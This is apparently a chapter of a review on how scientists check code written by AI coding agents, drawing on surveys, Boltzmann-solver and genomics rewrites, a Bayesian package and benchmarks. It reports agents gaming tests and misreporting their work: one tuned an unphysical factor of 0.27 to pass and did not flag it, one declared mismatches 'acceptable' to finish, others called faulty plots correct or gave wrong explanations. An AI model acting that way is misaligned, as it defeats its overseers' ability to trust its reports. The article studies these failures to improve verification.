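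Even an explanation written together with the code may be false, as the comment "merge close bursts" was. If a model has misread an equation, it is likely to repeat the misreading when it explains the code, so both contain the same error. Newer systems than the ChatGPT of 2024 presumably explain code better. But in the more recent projects that Li and colleagues collected, contributors still found that an agent's own assessment was not reliable evidence that its work was complete.

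### How scientists check AI-written code in practice

Eleven of the 14 researchers interviewed by O'Brien ran the generated code and inspected the output. Only two described an explicit way of testing it. Most were confident that they could catch errors, but the interviews and logs showed three cases in which a researcher had missed one. Two were the signal-processing program and the attention checks, and the third was a camera-control script of about 250 lines. ChatGPT added the feature that the researcher had asked for but removed the code that turned the cameras on. The researcher discovered this the next day, after a night without data. The missing data made that fault easy to notice, whereas the signal-processing program still produced data with the wrong smoothing window.

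A larger survey followed in July and August 2025. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (originally titled *More code, less validation*), O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 868 scientists who program, nearly all of them in the United States. Scientists who made less use of testing, code review and similar practices tended to feel more productive with AI, as did less experienced programmers. The best single predictor of perceived productivity was how many lines of generated code a person typically accepted at once, and those who accepted more than 100 felt the most productive.

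The researchers suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than how much they validate. This is plausible, but the correlation was modest (0.31, or about 10% of the variation). The survey did not measure code quality, and some scientists accept a long block as a skeleton and then rewrite most of it. The paper also cites an experiment that is more worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on reading code. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic randomly assigned programmers to work with or without a conversational assistant, and concluded that using the assistant impaired the programmers' ability to read and debug code.

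The written accounts discussed in the first section come from the same survey. O'Brien and colleagues could classify 506 of them, and only 98 of those (19.4%) mention reading the code. Researchers compared the output with an earlier or known result in 38 accounts (7.5%), asked the AI to explain its code in 14, and checked the mathematics by hand in 6. More experienced programmers were no more likely than less experienced ones to mention reading the code.

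These low figures partly reflect the tasks, since someone who asks for different colours in a chart can check the result by looking at it. Researchers were more careful with mathematical and scientific computing, the category closest to the epidemic program. Only 7 of the 59 accounts in that category describe running the code as the sole check, compared with 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging. Across all the accounts, researchers' confidence in their checking tended to rise with their trust in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone.

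*Scientific Software in the Age of Vibe Coding* (2026) draws on surveys and focus groups of scientific programmers to argue that the growing use of AI will strain the existing ways of keeping scientific software rigorous. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI write code with little human oversight. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, gives the stronger opinion that vibe coding in scientific programming is "almost certainly a recipe for disaster".

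In self-reports, people can't mention the faults they missed, and they may describe themselves as more careful than they were. O'Brien found the missed errors in the interviews only by looking at logs and asking about particular incidents, and three cases are too few to estimate how often people miss errors. A better study would plant known faults in AI-written scientific code and count how many the scientists found, much as Basili and Selby did with ordinary programs.

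The interviews, the survey and the analysis of written accounts also share a lead author, and the last two share respondents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. They mostly describe people using chat tools. Of the 506 researchers whose accounts were usable, 312 named ChatGPT as their main tool and only 7 named Claude Code, a coding agent. An agent can write far more code than a chat user would paste in by hand, and it can run its own checks. O'Brien and colleagues expect that scientists who use agents may spend less time devising checks and more time judging whether the agent's checks were appropriate.

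## How far does comparison with an older program go?

When an established program already does the same job, a coding agent can compare its own version with it after every change, without anyone having to read the code. An established program is called a reference program if the tester treats its output as correct. Treating the output as correct is a stronger assumption than a pseudo-oracle requires, because the tester takes the new program to be wrong whenever the two disagree.

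Scientists have good reason to rewrite a working program if it is too slow, its authors have stopped maintaining it, or it lacks a feature that people now need. Several published successes of coding agents in science are rewrites of this kind.

### A cosmology solver in a few days

Cosmologists use programs called Boltzmann solvers to predict what the afterglow of the Big Bang should look like for a given mix of ordinary matter, dark matter and other ingredients. The two standard solvers are CLASS and CAMB. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new solver with CLASS as the reference program. The new solver had to be "differentiable", meaning it also computes how much each prediction changes when an input changes slightly. This lets researchers fit the model to data much faster.

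Mishra-Sharma works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and does not specialise in these solvers. He gave the agent a written plan and told it to log what it had tried, so that later sessions would not repeat the same failures. He also told it to write tests against CLASS and run them as it worked. Then he mostly left it alone and checked its progress from his phone. The target was agreement within 0.1% in the main outputs, because CLASS and CAMB typically agree with each other to about that level. Choosing the tolerance this way seems sensible, since cosmologists already accept differences of about that size between the older programs.

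After a few days, the new solver agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its outputs. This is well short of the 0.1% target, though the post later describes the goal as "sub-percent accuracy". For comparison, *DISCO-DJ I* (2023) presents a differentiable solver, built by specialists, that agrees with CLASS and CAMB to roughly 0.1%. Mishra-Sharma points out that the specialists' solvers have only some of CLASS's features and typically took months or years to build. He doesn't consider his own solver ready for production, because it doesn't match CLASS acceptably in some regimes. The new solver's results come from Anthropic, and Claude reconstructed the record of how the accuracy had improved.

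Even so, someone without the expertise to write the solver got most of the way there in days, and the reference program made that possible. It helped the agent locate mistakes as well as detect them. In a Boltzmann solver, each stage feeds the next. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier version of the post, gives the example of a subtle error in the calculation of how the first atoms formed. The error shifts the calculated time at which light began to travel freely, which changes how much fine detail the afterglow should contain. The final output cannot show where such an error started, but the agent can compare intermediate values with those from CLASS and look for the first one that differs, much as Hatton compared the seismic packages after every processing step.

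A tester can also set the tolerance by measuring how much the reference program's own results vary between nearly identical runs. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, did this for their Python rewrite of the Community Land Model, which simulates the exchange of energy, water and carbon between land and air. They ran the old program ten extra times, changing the initial soil temperature by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree each time. A change that small is equivalent to a rounding error, but its effects grow as the simulation runs. The ten runs form 45 pairs, and the median difference between paired runs shows how much rounding alone can change the results.

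For 32 variables over five simulated years, the new program generally differed from the old one by less than this amount. During development, the team found that any mistake in the new program pushed the differences well above it. The method works whether people or agents write the new program, and it is much stricter than a round-number tolerance like the 5% under which the epidemic program's stray 0.9 went undetected.

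### Two rewrites in genomics

The OpenAI report by Li and colleagues, published in July 2026, covers a wider range of software. Its eight projects run from repairing the installation process of a file-reading library to redesigning whole programs, and the criteria for success varied as widely. For HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing, the output had to be identical to the last byte, while for MHCflurry, an immunology program, small numerical differences were acceptable. The contributors found agents most effective when they could check the result against something external, such as an older program.

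The projects are not a representative sample. The contributors had already finished the work when OpenAI collected their accounts, and they had followed no common procedure. They wrote the case studies themselves and are responsible for the numbers. Li and colleagues checked the accounts for consistency and looked at some of the public code. Since every project produced something its contributors considered worth reporting, the report cannot be used to estimate how often such projects fail. OpenAI also sells Codex, one of the agents used. According to the announcement by Li and colleagues, five teams used Codex alone and three combined it with Claude Code, although one of the case studies below names only Claude Code.

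That case study concerns rustar-aligner, a Rust rewrite of STAR. To find out which genes are active in a sample, biologists sequence millions of short RNA fragments, called reads, and STAR works out where in the genome each read came from. Many laboratories depend on STAR, but its developers seem to have stopped maintaining it. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute and others wrote rustar-aligner using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

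The comparison of the two programs used 10,000 reads from yeast and covered where each program placed a read, how it lined the read up with the genome and three related values. The programs agreed on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired reads. These figures leave out cases where STAR chooses at random between equally good positions. Neither program placed a read that the other failed to place.

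The agent got stuck at about 90% agreement. Several faults overlapped, so correcting one often lowered the overall agreement, and the agent then undid its correction. Ferguson's team got past this by letting the agent add output to STAR's code, so it could follow a single read through both programs and see where they diverged. They also had to tolerate worse test results along the way. One kind of fault they found was a "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than", which matters only when two values are exactly equal and is almost invisible in the output.

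The 99.8% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds. The programs differ on about 18 reads in 10,000, and at that rate they would disagree on about 340,000 reads in a large human dataset, which can contain 186 million. The rate for human data could well be different, because yeast is an easy test for a program like STAR. In human genes, the sequence that ends up in RNA usually lies in several separate pieces, and a read may span two of them. Few yeast genes are split this way.

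More faults appeared when the team ran rustar-aligner inside nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used series of programs for analysing RNA data. The aligner miscounted the reads it could not place. It added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average quality. It also left out information that a later program needed, which made that program's estimates of gene activity worse. The comparison on yeast reads had not covered quality scores, so even 100% agreement there would not have revealed the quality-score error.

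Ewels took more precautions of this kind with RustQC, his replacement for a set of older quality-control tools. He began with small tests of single tools and ended by running the whole nf-core/rnaseq pipeline twice, once with the old tools and once with RustQC, and comparing every value, column heading and file name. He used real public data from several organisms, and many faults appeared only with datasets of realistic size. The agent wrote the first version in days, but Ewels needed another month to make its output match. He reports that RustQC took about 15 minutes on the dataset of 186 million reads, instead of 15 and a half hours.

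Ewels does not name the model he used. He found that the agent usually knew about the remaining differences but tended to declare them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" so that it could finish. An agent that runs the comparison can therefore also loosen the criteria for a match, so Ewels did not let the agent decide what counted as one.

### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

*Physics Is All You Need?*, the cosmology case study mentioned in the first section, records in much more detail what happened between the agent and the tests. Nhat-Minh Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, published it in May 2026. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, he supervised Claude Code while it built CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. He says it ran Sonnet and Opus models but doesn't specify the versions. CLAX-PT builds on CLAX, which Nguyen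 worked on with Mishra-Sharma, so this project and Anthropic's are not entirely independent evidence.

The reference program was CLASS-PT, an established program written in C. The agent had to reproduce nine of its output curves, called spectra, which show how strongly matter or galaxies cluster at different scales. Nguyen had the tests in place before the agent wrote any code.

Nguyen documented 15 issues and credits the agent with solving ten by itself. In one, the agent had stored a table of numbers row by row although the reference stores it column by column, much like the swapped contact table in the epidemic program. Such faults produce a clear disagreement, which the agent could trace by comparing intermediate values with those from CLASS-PT. Nguyen sped up two more corrections by noticing that a result had the wrong size. The tests compared the shapes of curves, so they could not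 detect that a curve was too high by a constant factor.

The remaining trouble came from how astronomers measure distance. They use a galaxy's redshift to infer its distance, but the galaxy's motion towards or away from us also affects the redshift, so clustering looks different along the line of sight than across it. Three of the nine spectra ignore this effect, and those matched CLASS-PT to within 1% early on. The other six describe how clustering varies with direction, and their errors ranged from 8% to 86%.

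Sound waves in the early universe left faint ripples in the spectra, and the movement of matter since then has partly smoothed them out. The agent's design assumed the same amount of smoothing in every direction, which let it work out the dependence on direction in advance and store it as tables of coefficients. But the movement of galaxies makes the smoothing stronger along the line of sight. In Nguyen's formula, the quantity that controls the smoothing is (1 + f)² times as large along the line of sight as across it, where f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows. At the redshift he used for testing, f is roughly 0.7, so the factor is nearly three. No finite set of such tables can represent this uneven smoothing exactly.

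From session 24 to session 56, the agent adjusted coefficients, added terms and compared its tables with the reference code. Each correction improved one spectrum and made another worse. The agent kept a log, as in Anthropic's project, and so avoided repeating attempts. But because every attempt in the log was new, nothing in it indicated a problem with the approach as a whole.

CLASS-PT contains code for both kinds of smoothing. The agent had found both versions in its first sessions and chosen to copy the simpler one. Nguyen suggested that the design might be wrong and asked the agent to reconsider whether it could represent the physics at all, but the agent defended the design and kept adjusting coefficients. It switched to the other version only after Nguyen told it that the smoothing depends on direction. It then rebuilt the calculation in one session, computing the spectrum at a series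 of angles and combining the results. The errors fell to between 1% and 2%, and seven of the nine spectra passed.

The tests comparing the code with CLASS-PT kept failing throughout these 33 sessions, as they should have, but the agent could not tell from the failures what kind of change would make the tests pass.

### The number 0.27

The two spectra that still failed were off by 1–2% near the ripples. The agent traced the problem to this formula:

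P(k) = P_nw(k) + e^(−Σ²k²)(1 + Σ²k²)P_w(k)

Here k stands for scale (a larger k means a smaller scale), P_nw is the smooth part of the spectrum, P_w is the ripples, and Σ² sets how strongly the ripples are smoothed. The exponential shrinks the ripples, and the bracket after it partly reverses this because other terms in the calculation already contain some of the smoothing, which the program would otherwise count twice.

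The theory fixes that bracket completely. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of calculation, gives the general rule, which requires the coefficient of Σ²k² to be exactly 1 at this level of approximation. With x = Σ²k², e^(−x)(1 + x) is about 1 − x²/2 when x is small. The part of the smoothing proportional to x cancels, as it should, because the other terms supply it.

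The agent introduced a new factor, α, into this correction, tried values between 0 and 1, and settled on 0.27. Nguyen's description is a little unclear about where α goes, but the reading that makes numerical sense is e^(−x)(1 + αx). With α = 0.27 this is about 1 − 0.73x for small x, so the program counted 73% of that part of the smoothing twice.

A mistake like this can improve the results by partly offsetting an existing one. The formula still used the same smoothing in every direction, which left the ripples too strong along the line of sight. Counting some of the smoothing twice would weaken them and bring the two failing spectra closer to CLASS-PT. It would also make the ripples too weak in the three spectra that don't account for direction, but apparently by less than the tests' 1% tolerance. Nguyen does not give this explanation, but it fits the errors he reports.

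All nine spectra now passed. The agent had picked 0.27 because that value kept the worst error across the nine below 1%, so it had chosen the number using the same comparisons that were supposed to test it. These comparisons used one redshift and one set of values for the properties of the universe.

Nguyen objected that 0.27 does not stand for anything. It isn't a parameter in CLASS-PT, and nobody had derived it from the theory. The other adjustable numbers in the calculation each represent an identifiable physical effect. Nguyen had banned fudge factors in his written instructions from the start, but the agent did not report 0.27 as one because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. The proper correction was three lines of code that applied the direction-dependent smoothing to this formula as well. All nine spectra then passed without a tuned number. The largest errors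 that Nguyen lists for the finished program range from 0.31% to 1.43%, depending on the type of spectrum.

The epidemic program shows that a number tuned to match the reference on one set of inputs can give very wrong answers on others. Suppose the reference program assumes that 10% of the population is immune from the start, and an agent's version leaves this out. With b = 0.3 and g = 0.1, the reference predicts that 82% of the population will be infected, while the agent's version predicts 94%. The agent finds that multiplying b by 0.703 brings its answer down to 82%, and the test passes. For a milder disease, with b lowered to 0.15, the reference predicts 42%, but the agent's version predicts 10%.

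### What exposed the tuned number

Nguyen's paper is inconsistent about what exposed the problem. The abstract lists testing at varied parameter values among the practices critical for catching what the other tests had missed, but the body says that such testing ran from the beginning of the project and did not catch the 0.27. One passage credits a question Nguyen asked the agent, which was whether α corresponded to anything in the theory or came from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it did neither. Another passage credits a trial with α set to zero, in which the errors in the spectra that ignore direction rose above 1%.

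That trial would prove little without some knowledge of the physics, because removing a genuine effect also makes a program disagree with its reference. Setting the recovery rate in the epidemic program to zero would do this, for example. The agent had introduced α to correct two spectra that depend on direction, but changing it worsened spectra that don't depend on direction. This suggests that α was offsetting another error, and Nguyen likewise concluded that it was compensating for a structural defect in the program. I think the question about the theory is more decisive than the trial, because it would have exposed the 0.27 whatever the trial had shown.

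It is also unclear why the tests at varied parameter values missed it. Nguyen says the number would give wrong predictions for any other set of cosmological values, but he does not report what errors it gave there. The agent added the number and replaced it within 50 minutes, so perhaps nobody ran those tests in between. The errors may also have stayed within the tolerance. Testing at varied values is still good advice, as the epidemic example shows, but this episode is not evidence that it works.

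The study has other limits, most of which Nguyen acknowledges. It covers one project and one supervisor. The development log records what changed but not who suggested it, so the division of credit rests partly on Nguyen's memory, checked against the agent's own review of the log. The full transcripts had been deleted by the time he wanted to examine them. He rates his confidence in 13 of the 15 entries as medium. He also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the study could hardly have found cases where the agent was right and he was wrong.

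I put less weight on Nguyen's main conclusion, that how he supervised the agent mattered more than the model's ability. He did not repeat the project with a different model or with less supervision. Ewels had tried rewrites like RustQC in 2025 without success, and he attributes the later success to better models as well as better tools for running them. But Nguyen's account of the 0.27 does not depend on that conclusion, because he could show from the theory alone that the number was wrong.

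### When the reference program is wrong

If the older program contains an error, comparison with it rejects a correct program. Suppose the stray 0.9 is in an old Fortran epidemic program that a health ministry has used for years, and an agent translates the program into Python. A faithful translation gives 92% and passes. If the agent works from the equations instead and gets 94%, its program fails, and the agent will keep debugging correct code until it has put the 0.9 back in. NASA's Mars model contained its cloud error for years, and a rewrite tested against it in that time would have had to reproduce the error to pass.

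One of the OpenAI projects shows the same problem in a real reference program. BamSurgeon inserts known mutations into real DNA data so researchers can test whether other programs find them. The company MinosAI used GPT-5.5 Pro and Codex to build a faster replacement, HelixForge. Before replacing BamSurgeon, the team examined its output and found an unusual pattern of confidence scores in the reads BamSurgeon had edited. Around 1,971 reads per run had this pattern, compared with about 0.4 per run for HelixForge. These are the company's own figures, and the code is not public. If the team had required identical output, as the HI.SIM project did, they would have had to copy the pattern.

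They found it because geneticists looked at the output and asked whether it resembled real data. Comparing HelixForge with BamSurgeon could show that the two differed, but someone still had to decide which was better.

A reference program also contains deliberate simplifications, and a copy inherits them. Many programs for galaxy clustering simplify the way smoothing enters the harder integrals, because the exact version is slow to compute. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* avoids this simplification in its main results and adopts it only for a comparison with CLASS-PT. The paper confirms that the simplification makes a negligible difference to the cosmological conclusions, at least at the level of approximation that CLAX-PT uses. Checking this required doing the calculation both ways, and a program built to match CLASS-PT has only the simplified version.

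Copying an older program's faults is the right choice for some purposes. A laboratory halfway through a ten-year study may prefer a new program that makes the same mistakes as the old one, so that its early and late results are comparable. Ferguson's team also saw close agreement with STAR as a way to win its users' confidence. The 99.8% figure measures how well rustar-aligner serves that purpose, but not how often either program puts a read in the right place.

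### Inputs and outputs that nobody compared

Mishra-Sharma noticed that for a while his agent had been testing its solver with only one set of inputs, which made it much less likely to catch mistakes. Varying the inputs is the obvious fix, but a comparison can also be too narrow in other ways.

A comparison with an older program can miss errors if the runs are too short. The Community Land Model updates some quantities only once a year, and the new values affect the simulation only after that, so Yuan and colleagues ran both programs for five years. An eleven-month test could have missed an error in those updates, however many variables they compared. Their five-year run covers only one configuration of the model, with land use fixed as it was in 2000, so their claim that the two programs are scientifically identical holds for that configuration but not necessarily for others.

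The comparison can also leave out the feature people wanted from the new program. Yuan and colleagues, like Mishra-Sharma and Nguyen, wanted a program that computes derivatives. The old land model has no built-in way to do that, so Yuan and colleagues had to estimate the derivatives by changing the initial soil temperature slightly and running the model again. They tried this in 122,216 cases and got a usable estimate in 87,475. The new program's derivatives agreed with about 96% of those estimates. In the 28% of cases without a usable estimate, the results did not settle on a value, often because a small change in temperature made the soil freeze or thaw. In CLAX-PT, some corrections to the derivatives came after all nine spectra had matched. Those corrections were made after the version that Nguyen studied, and he left them out of his 15 issues.

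With enough different inputs, tests would presumably expose a number like 0.27, since a wrong mechanism is unlikely to match a right one everywhere. But the standard description of the universe has six adjustable parameters, and trying five values of each in every combination takes 15,625 runs of both programs. An agent that sees all the results can also tune its numbers to them. Nguyen proposes a less demanding check to run alongside the tests. Whenever an agent introduces a number, it should have to say which quantity in the theory the number represents, and the tests should run again with that number set to an extreme value. The agent in his study answered correctly when he asked where α came from, but it had not raised the question itself, and all its tests had passed.

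## What happens when there is no older program to compare with?

When an agent adds something new to a program, the older version has no output to compare with the new part. Scientists then need other evidence that the new part works, and a faulty program can pass a badly chosen test. In one project in the OpenAI report by Li and colleagues, coding agents first rewrote a statistics package and then extended it, with quite different results.

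### A statistics package, rewritten and extended

Marketing researchers use the package, bayesm, to estimate things like how much customers care about price. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite it in Rust, mostly by typing "continue" until the model reported that it had finished. They spent less than five hours guiding it. Ho is also one of the OpenAI report's two lead authors, and the results below come from him and Bai.

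The package does Bayesian statistics, which combines what someone believed beforehand with new data. The result, called the "posterior", gives the probability of each possible value of an unknown number. After seeing case counts, for example, an epidemiologist might conclude that b probably lies between 0.28 and 0.32. There is usually no formula for the posterior, so a program called a sampler draws thousands of random values from it, with probable values turning up more often. The average of the draws is an estimate of b, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is.

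Two correct samplers won't produce the same numbers, because the draws are random, so Bai and Ho compared averages. They divided the difference between the old and new averages by the posterior's standard deviation (a measure of its spread) and counted anything above 0.25 as a failure. Their main test used a survey in which 332 people chose between digital cameras. The largest scaled difference in any run was 0.237, so the rewrite passed. It was also 2.3 to 9.5 times as fast as the original.

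This tolerance is stricter when there are more data. The stray 0.9 in the epidemic program shifts the estimate of b from 0.3 to 0.333. If there are enough data to give b a standard deviation of 0.01, the shift is more than three standard deviations and the faulty program fails. If there are only a few cases and the standard deviation is 0.15, the shift is 0.22 standard deviations and the program passes.

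The agents then added two extensions. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a different way of sampling, including a popular variant called NUTS. The original package doesn't offer either, so Bai and Ho compared them with the rewrite's standard samplers. The other extension, HART, lets customers' preferences depend on their characteristics in more complicated ways. A separate package already did this, so HART had an original, but the agents had to fit it into a different program. Both extensions were defective at first. The case study doesn't say which model wrote them.

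### The inverted scale

An HMC sampler explores the posterior in small steps, which should be longer for parameters with wide posteriors and shorter for those with narrow ones. To scale the steps, the sampler estimates each parameter's variance. The agents' code instead returned one divided by the variance.

In HMC, the typical step for a parameter is ε√s, where s is the parameter's scale and ε is a general step size that the sampler tunes automatically. Suppose one parameter has a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 9, so their standard deviations are 1 and 3:

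| | Variance 1 | Variance 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scale | 1 | 9 |
| Step | ε | 3ε |
| Step relative to standard deviation | ε | ε |
| Inverted scale | 1 | 1/9 |
| Step | ε | ε/3 |
| Step relative to standard deviation | ε | ε/9 |

With the correct scale, both parameters move by the same fraction of their spread, but with the inverted scale, the wider parameter moves nine times too slowly. Tuning ε can't correct this because it applies to both parameters. Making ε nine times larger would give the wider parameter the right step size, but the narrower one would overshoot so badly that the sampler would reject many moves, so ε stays small.

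If both variances are 9, the inverted scale gives steps of ε/3 for both parameters instead of 3ε. The automatic tuning then makes ε nine times larger, which gives every step the correct length. The fault is still in the code but has no effect on the draws.

Bai and Ho first tested the new samplers on a model of simulated customers' choices, with four coefficients and then with eight. The parameters all had roughly the same spread. The new samplers' averages were within 0.1 standard deviations of the standard sampler's, and NUTS produced useful draws about 1.4 times as fast, so the extension looked like a success.

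The fault appeared when they tried a model for counts, in which one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as the others. Its variance was therefore about 81 times as large, a much worse mismatch than in the table. The wide parameter hardly moved during the whole run.

Two common checks exposed this problem without requiring the right answer. The first is to run a sampler several times and see whether the runs agree, since runs that disagree cannot all have covered the posterior. The new samplers failed this check. The second is the effective sample size, which estimates how many independent draws would be as informative as the sampler's actual draws. Bai and Ho required at least 400 for every parameter, but with NUTS, the wide parameter reached only 224. This check could still mislead someone who looked only at the narrow parameters. The effective sample size is normally lower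 than the number of draws, but with the basic version of HMC it was about 3.6 times higher for some narrow parameters, because the draws kept jumping from one side of the posterior to the other.

Bai and Ho then compared the scales the sampler had learned with the true variances and found that each scale was the reciprocal of the correct value. After the correction, the runs agreed.

### A fault that the averages missed

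The inverted scale made the sampler slow, but HMC eventually gives the right posterior with any positive scales. The other sampling fault was worse, because running the program for longer would not have helped. NUTS automatically sets how far to travel between draws, and the agents' code constructed these paths incorrectly. This biased a covariance parameter, which describes how customers' preferences vary. Bai and Ho had compared only the average preferences, which agreed.

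A company that uses such a model to decide which customers should get a discount needs to know how much customers differ, so agreement on the average customer is not enough. The original rewrite also passed mainly because its averages agreed. This doesn't mean that it contains a similar fault, but meeting its criterion doesn't show that it is correct.

Bai and Ho found the bias with a procedure called simulation-based calibration. An epidemiologist could use it on a sampler for b as follows:

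1. Draw a "true" value of b at random from the range considered plausible beforehand.
2. Simulate an epidemic with that value and record the cases.
3. Give the cases to the sampler and collect, say, 99 draws of b.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the true value.
5. Repeat this many times.

If the sampler is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. If it tends to overestimate b, low counts are too common. Bai and Ho ran 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model. For the covariance parameter, the counts were lopsided before the correction and roughly even afterwards.

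The tester chose the true value, so nobody has to know the answer for real data. But the test can miss an error that the simulation and the sampler share. If the stray 0.9 is only in the sampler, the simulated epidemic spreads at b = 0.3, the sampler finds about 0.333, and the counts are lopsided. The counts come out even if both use the faulty epidemic program, because the errors cancel.

### Highly correlated and still wrong

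For HART, Bai and Ho compared the new version with the original package on the original's own example, a dataset of 946 bank customers. Both programs predicted 14 coefficients for each customer, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.991. Yet for 11 of the 14 coefficients, the average across customers differed by more than the tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations. The example's main coefficient was off by 1.2.

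Correlation is a poor test of agreement because it ignores constant differences. If the original predicts 1, 2 and 3 for three customers and the new program predicts 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every prediction is wrong. Calculating a single correlation across all 14 coefficients also makes it easier to get a high value. If some coefficients are strongly positive and others strongly negative, a program that gets only this broad pattern right will correlate well with the original.

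The cause was a simplification the agents had made. HART pulls its estimates towards zero unless there is good evidence in the data against doing so. The original adjusts the strength of this pull to the scale of each coefficient, but the agents had used one fixed number for all of them. When Bai and Ho tried a stronger and a weaker pull, the model explained from 6% to 27% of the variation between customers, compared with 21% for the original. So someone could have tuned the number until the program also gave 21%, much as Nguyen's agent settled on 0.27, and some coefficients would still have been wrong.

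Bai and Ho restored the original rule and corrected a separate inefficiency. The new version had been 3.6 times slower than the original and became 2.6 times faster. They don't give a new count of the coefficients outside the tolerance, which would have been the most direct way to show that the correction worked.

They conclude that the rewrite went better because the agents could compare each function with the original, whereas the extensions depended on choices that the reference output didn't show. This is plausible, but it rests on one project, and the extensions may have been harder to write. HART also shows that an existing program is of limited use if the comparison is too loose. A tester who had looked only at the correlation would have accepted it.

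### Looking at 900 plots

James Ferguson, who also worked on rustar-aligner, used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to expand kuva, a library for drawing scientific plots. He wrote the first 11 types of plot by hand, and the agent helped him bring the total to more than 60. Automatic tests can check that a point has the right coordinates, but they can't easily check whether a person can read the plot.

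The agent often declared plots correct when they had overlapping labels, a wrong axis or a part that was upside down. Ferguson therefore made every test draw a plot, and he checks plots of every type by eye. There are now more than 900, which takes two and a half hours at ten seconds each.

This works because most people can see that two labels overlap. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the person is a fairly good oracle. It would not help with bayesm, because nobody can look at a posterior average and see that it is 1.2 standard deviations too low. Ferguson bases his view that no model can judge plots well on his own experience with these versions of Claude, and later models may be better.

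### The right result for the wrong reason

An agent can also get a good result and misunderstand why it is good. Eulig (2026), a physicist at Harvard, calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" in *Position*. Eulig gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons both produce flashes of light as they pass, and the agents had to find out whether they could use the photons' arrival times to tell the two particles apart.

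One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one. When the particle passes 10 metres from the detector, this share is about 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 attempts under four sets of instructions. All five attempts reproduced the result when the instructions included the formula, but when the model had to find a measure by itself, none of the five attempts found one that worked over the whole range of distances.

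Three of those five made the same mistake. They calculated the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration, which at 10 metres was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. This distinguishes the particles well, but the agents explained it by saying that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light, when muons do. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so they are more likely to include a few very late ones. If nearly all the photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds but one arrives at 100, the first quarter of the event lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains every photon except the late one. The agents were therefore measuring the number of photons. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the share was 51% for both.

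In another set of instructions, Eulig included a false statement about electrons. The agent rejected it in all five attempts because the data contradicted it. But in one attempt, the agent then justified its choice of measure by claiming that muon light arrival times spread over 10–15 nanoseconds, when its own table gave 6.73. So an agent may check someone else's claim against the data without checking its own.

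Eulig found right-looking results with wrong explanations in 4 of the 20 attempts with Claude and in 3 of 8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The conference's abstract for *Position* gives 4 of 8 for Gemini, probably because the full paper classes one attempt differently. Eulig recalculated the result of that attempt and found it was wrong. These counts aren't enough to estimate how common the problem is, and Eulig doesn't claim that they are. He studied one simulation and classified all the attempts himself, and the Gemini models date from 2025.

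Eulig's main remedy is to use the agent's explanation to predict what will happen under conditions the agent did not use to support it, and then run the simulation under those conditions. This exposed four of the seven cases. He found the other three, the ones with the misleading time window, by calculating the one-nanosecond measure on the same data, which only someone who already knows a good measure can do. He devised both checks after classifying the attempts, so it isn't surprising that together they catch all seven.

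As far as Eulig reports, the agents' programs in these seven cases calculated what the agents intended. The agents misunderstood the physics, so even a perfect test oracle for the code would have passed the programs.

### How common are silent errors?

The best recent evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on 119 tasks from 98 scientific software projects. The agents could run some tests while they worked, and the researchers later ran others that the agents had not seen. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best result, passing all the hidden tests in 57 tasks (47.9%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 42.0% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 40.3%.

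Scores on the visible tests were much higher. Claude averaged 96.6%, the score it would get by passing all of them in 115 of the 119 tasks. The remaining four tasks match the four attempts that Xu and colleagues list as not having run properly. If that reading is right, Claude's code passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test in 58 tasks, nearly half of the total. For DeepSeek the figure is 69.

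Not all of these are silent errors, since a program can also fail a hidden test by crashing. Many of the repairs were also partly right, as Claude passed about 75% of the hidden tests on average. But in each case, a scientist with only the visible tests would have thought the problem was solved.

Some of the tasks include faults that would be easy to miss. One task involves software that calculates tropical cyclone winds. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific, and a program that handles the jump badly can miss the wind or put it in the wrong place. Tests with Atlantic storms would never reveal this fault.

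Xu and colleagues sorted Claude's 58 failures by cause. In 24, the repair relied on a wrong or incomplete scientific idea. In 21, it corrected one part of the software but not others that depended on it, and in 11 it worked for the cases the agent had seen but not for related ones. In the other two, it treated only the symptom. Giving agents more scientific information had mixed results. On 91 tasks, it raised the number solved by the smaller DeepSeek-V4-flash from 15 to 21 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 33 to 29. Such small differences could be due to chance.

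The failure rate also depends heavily on the task. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMSciCode*, removed 624 functions from the code behind published papers and asked AI systems to write them again, using the paper's description and the surrounding code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 got 88.8% right. GPT-5.4, which was not run as an agent, got 59.9%. Human experts who could look things up got 86.7%, but they attempted only 30 problems, so they can't really be ranked against Claude Code.

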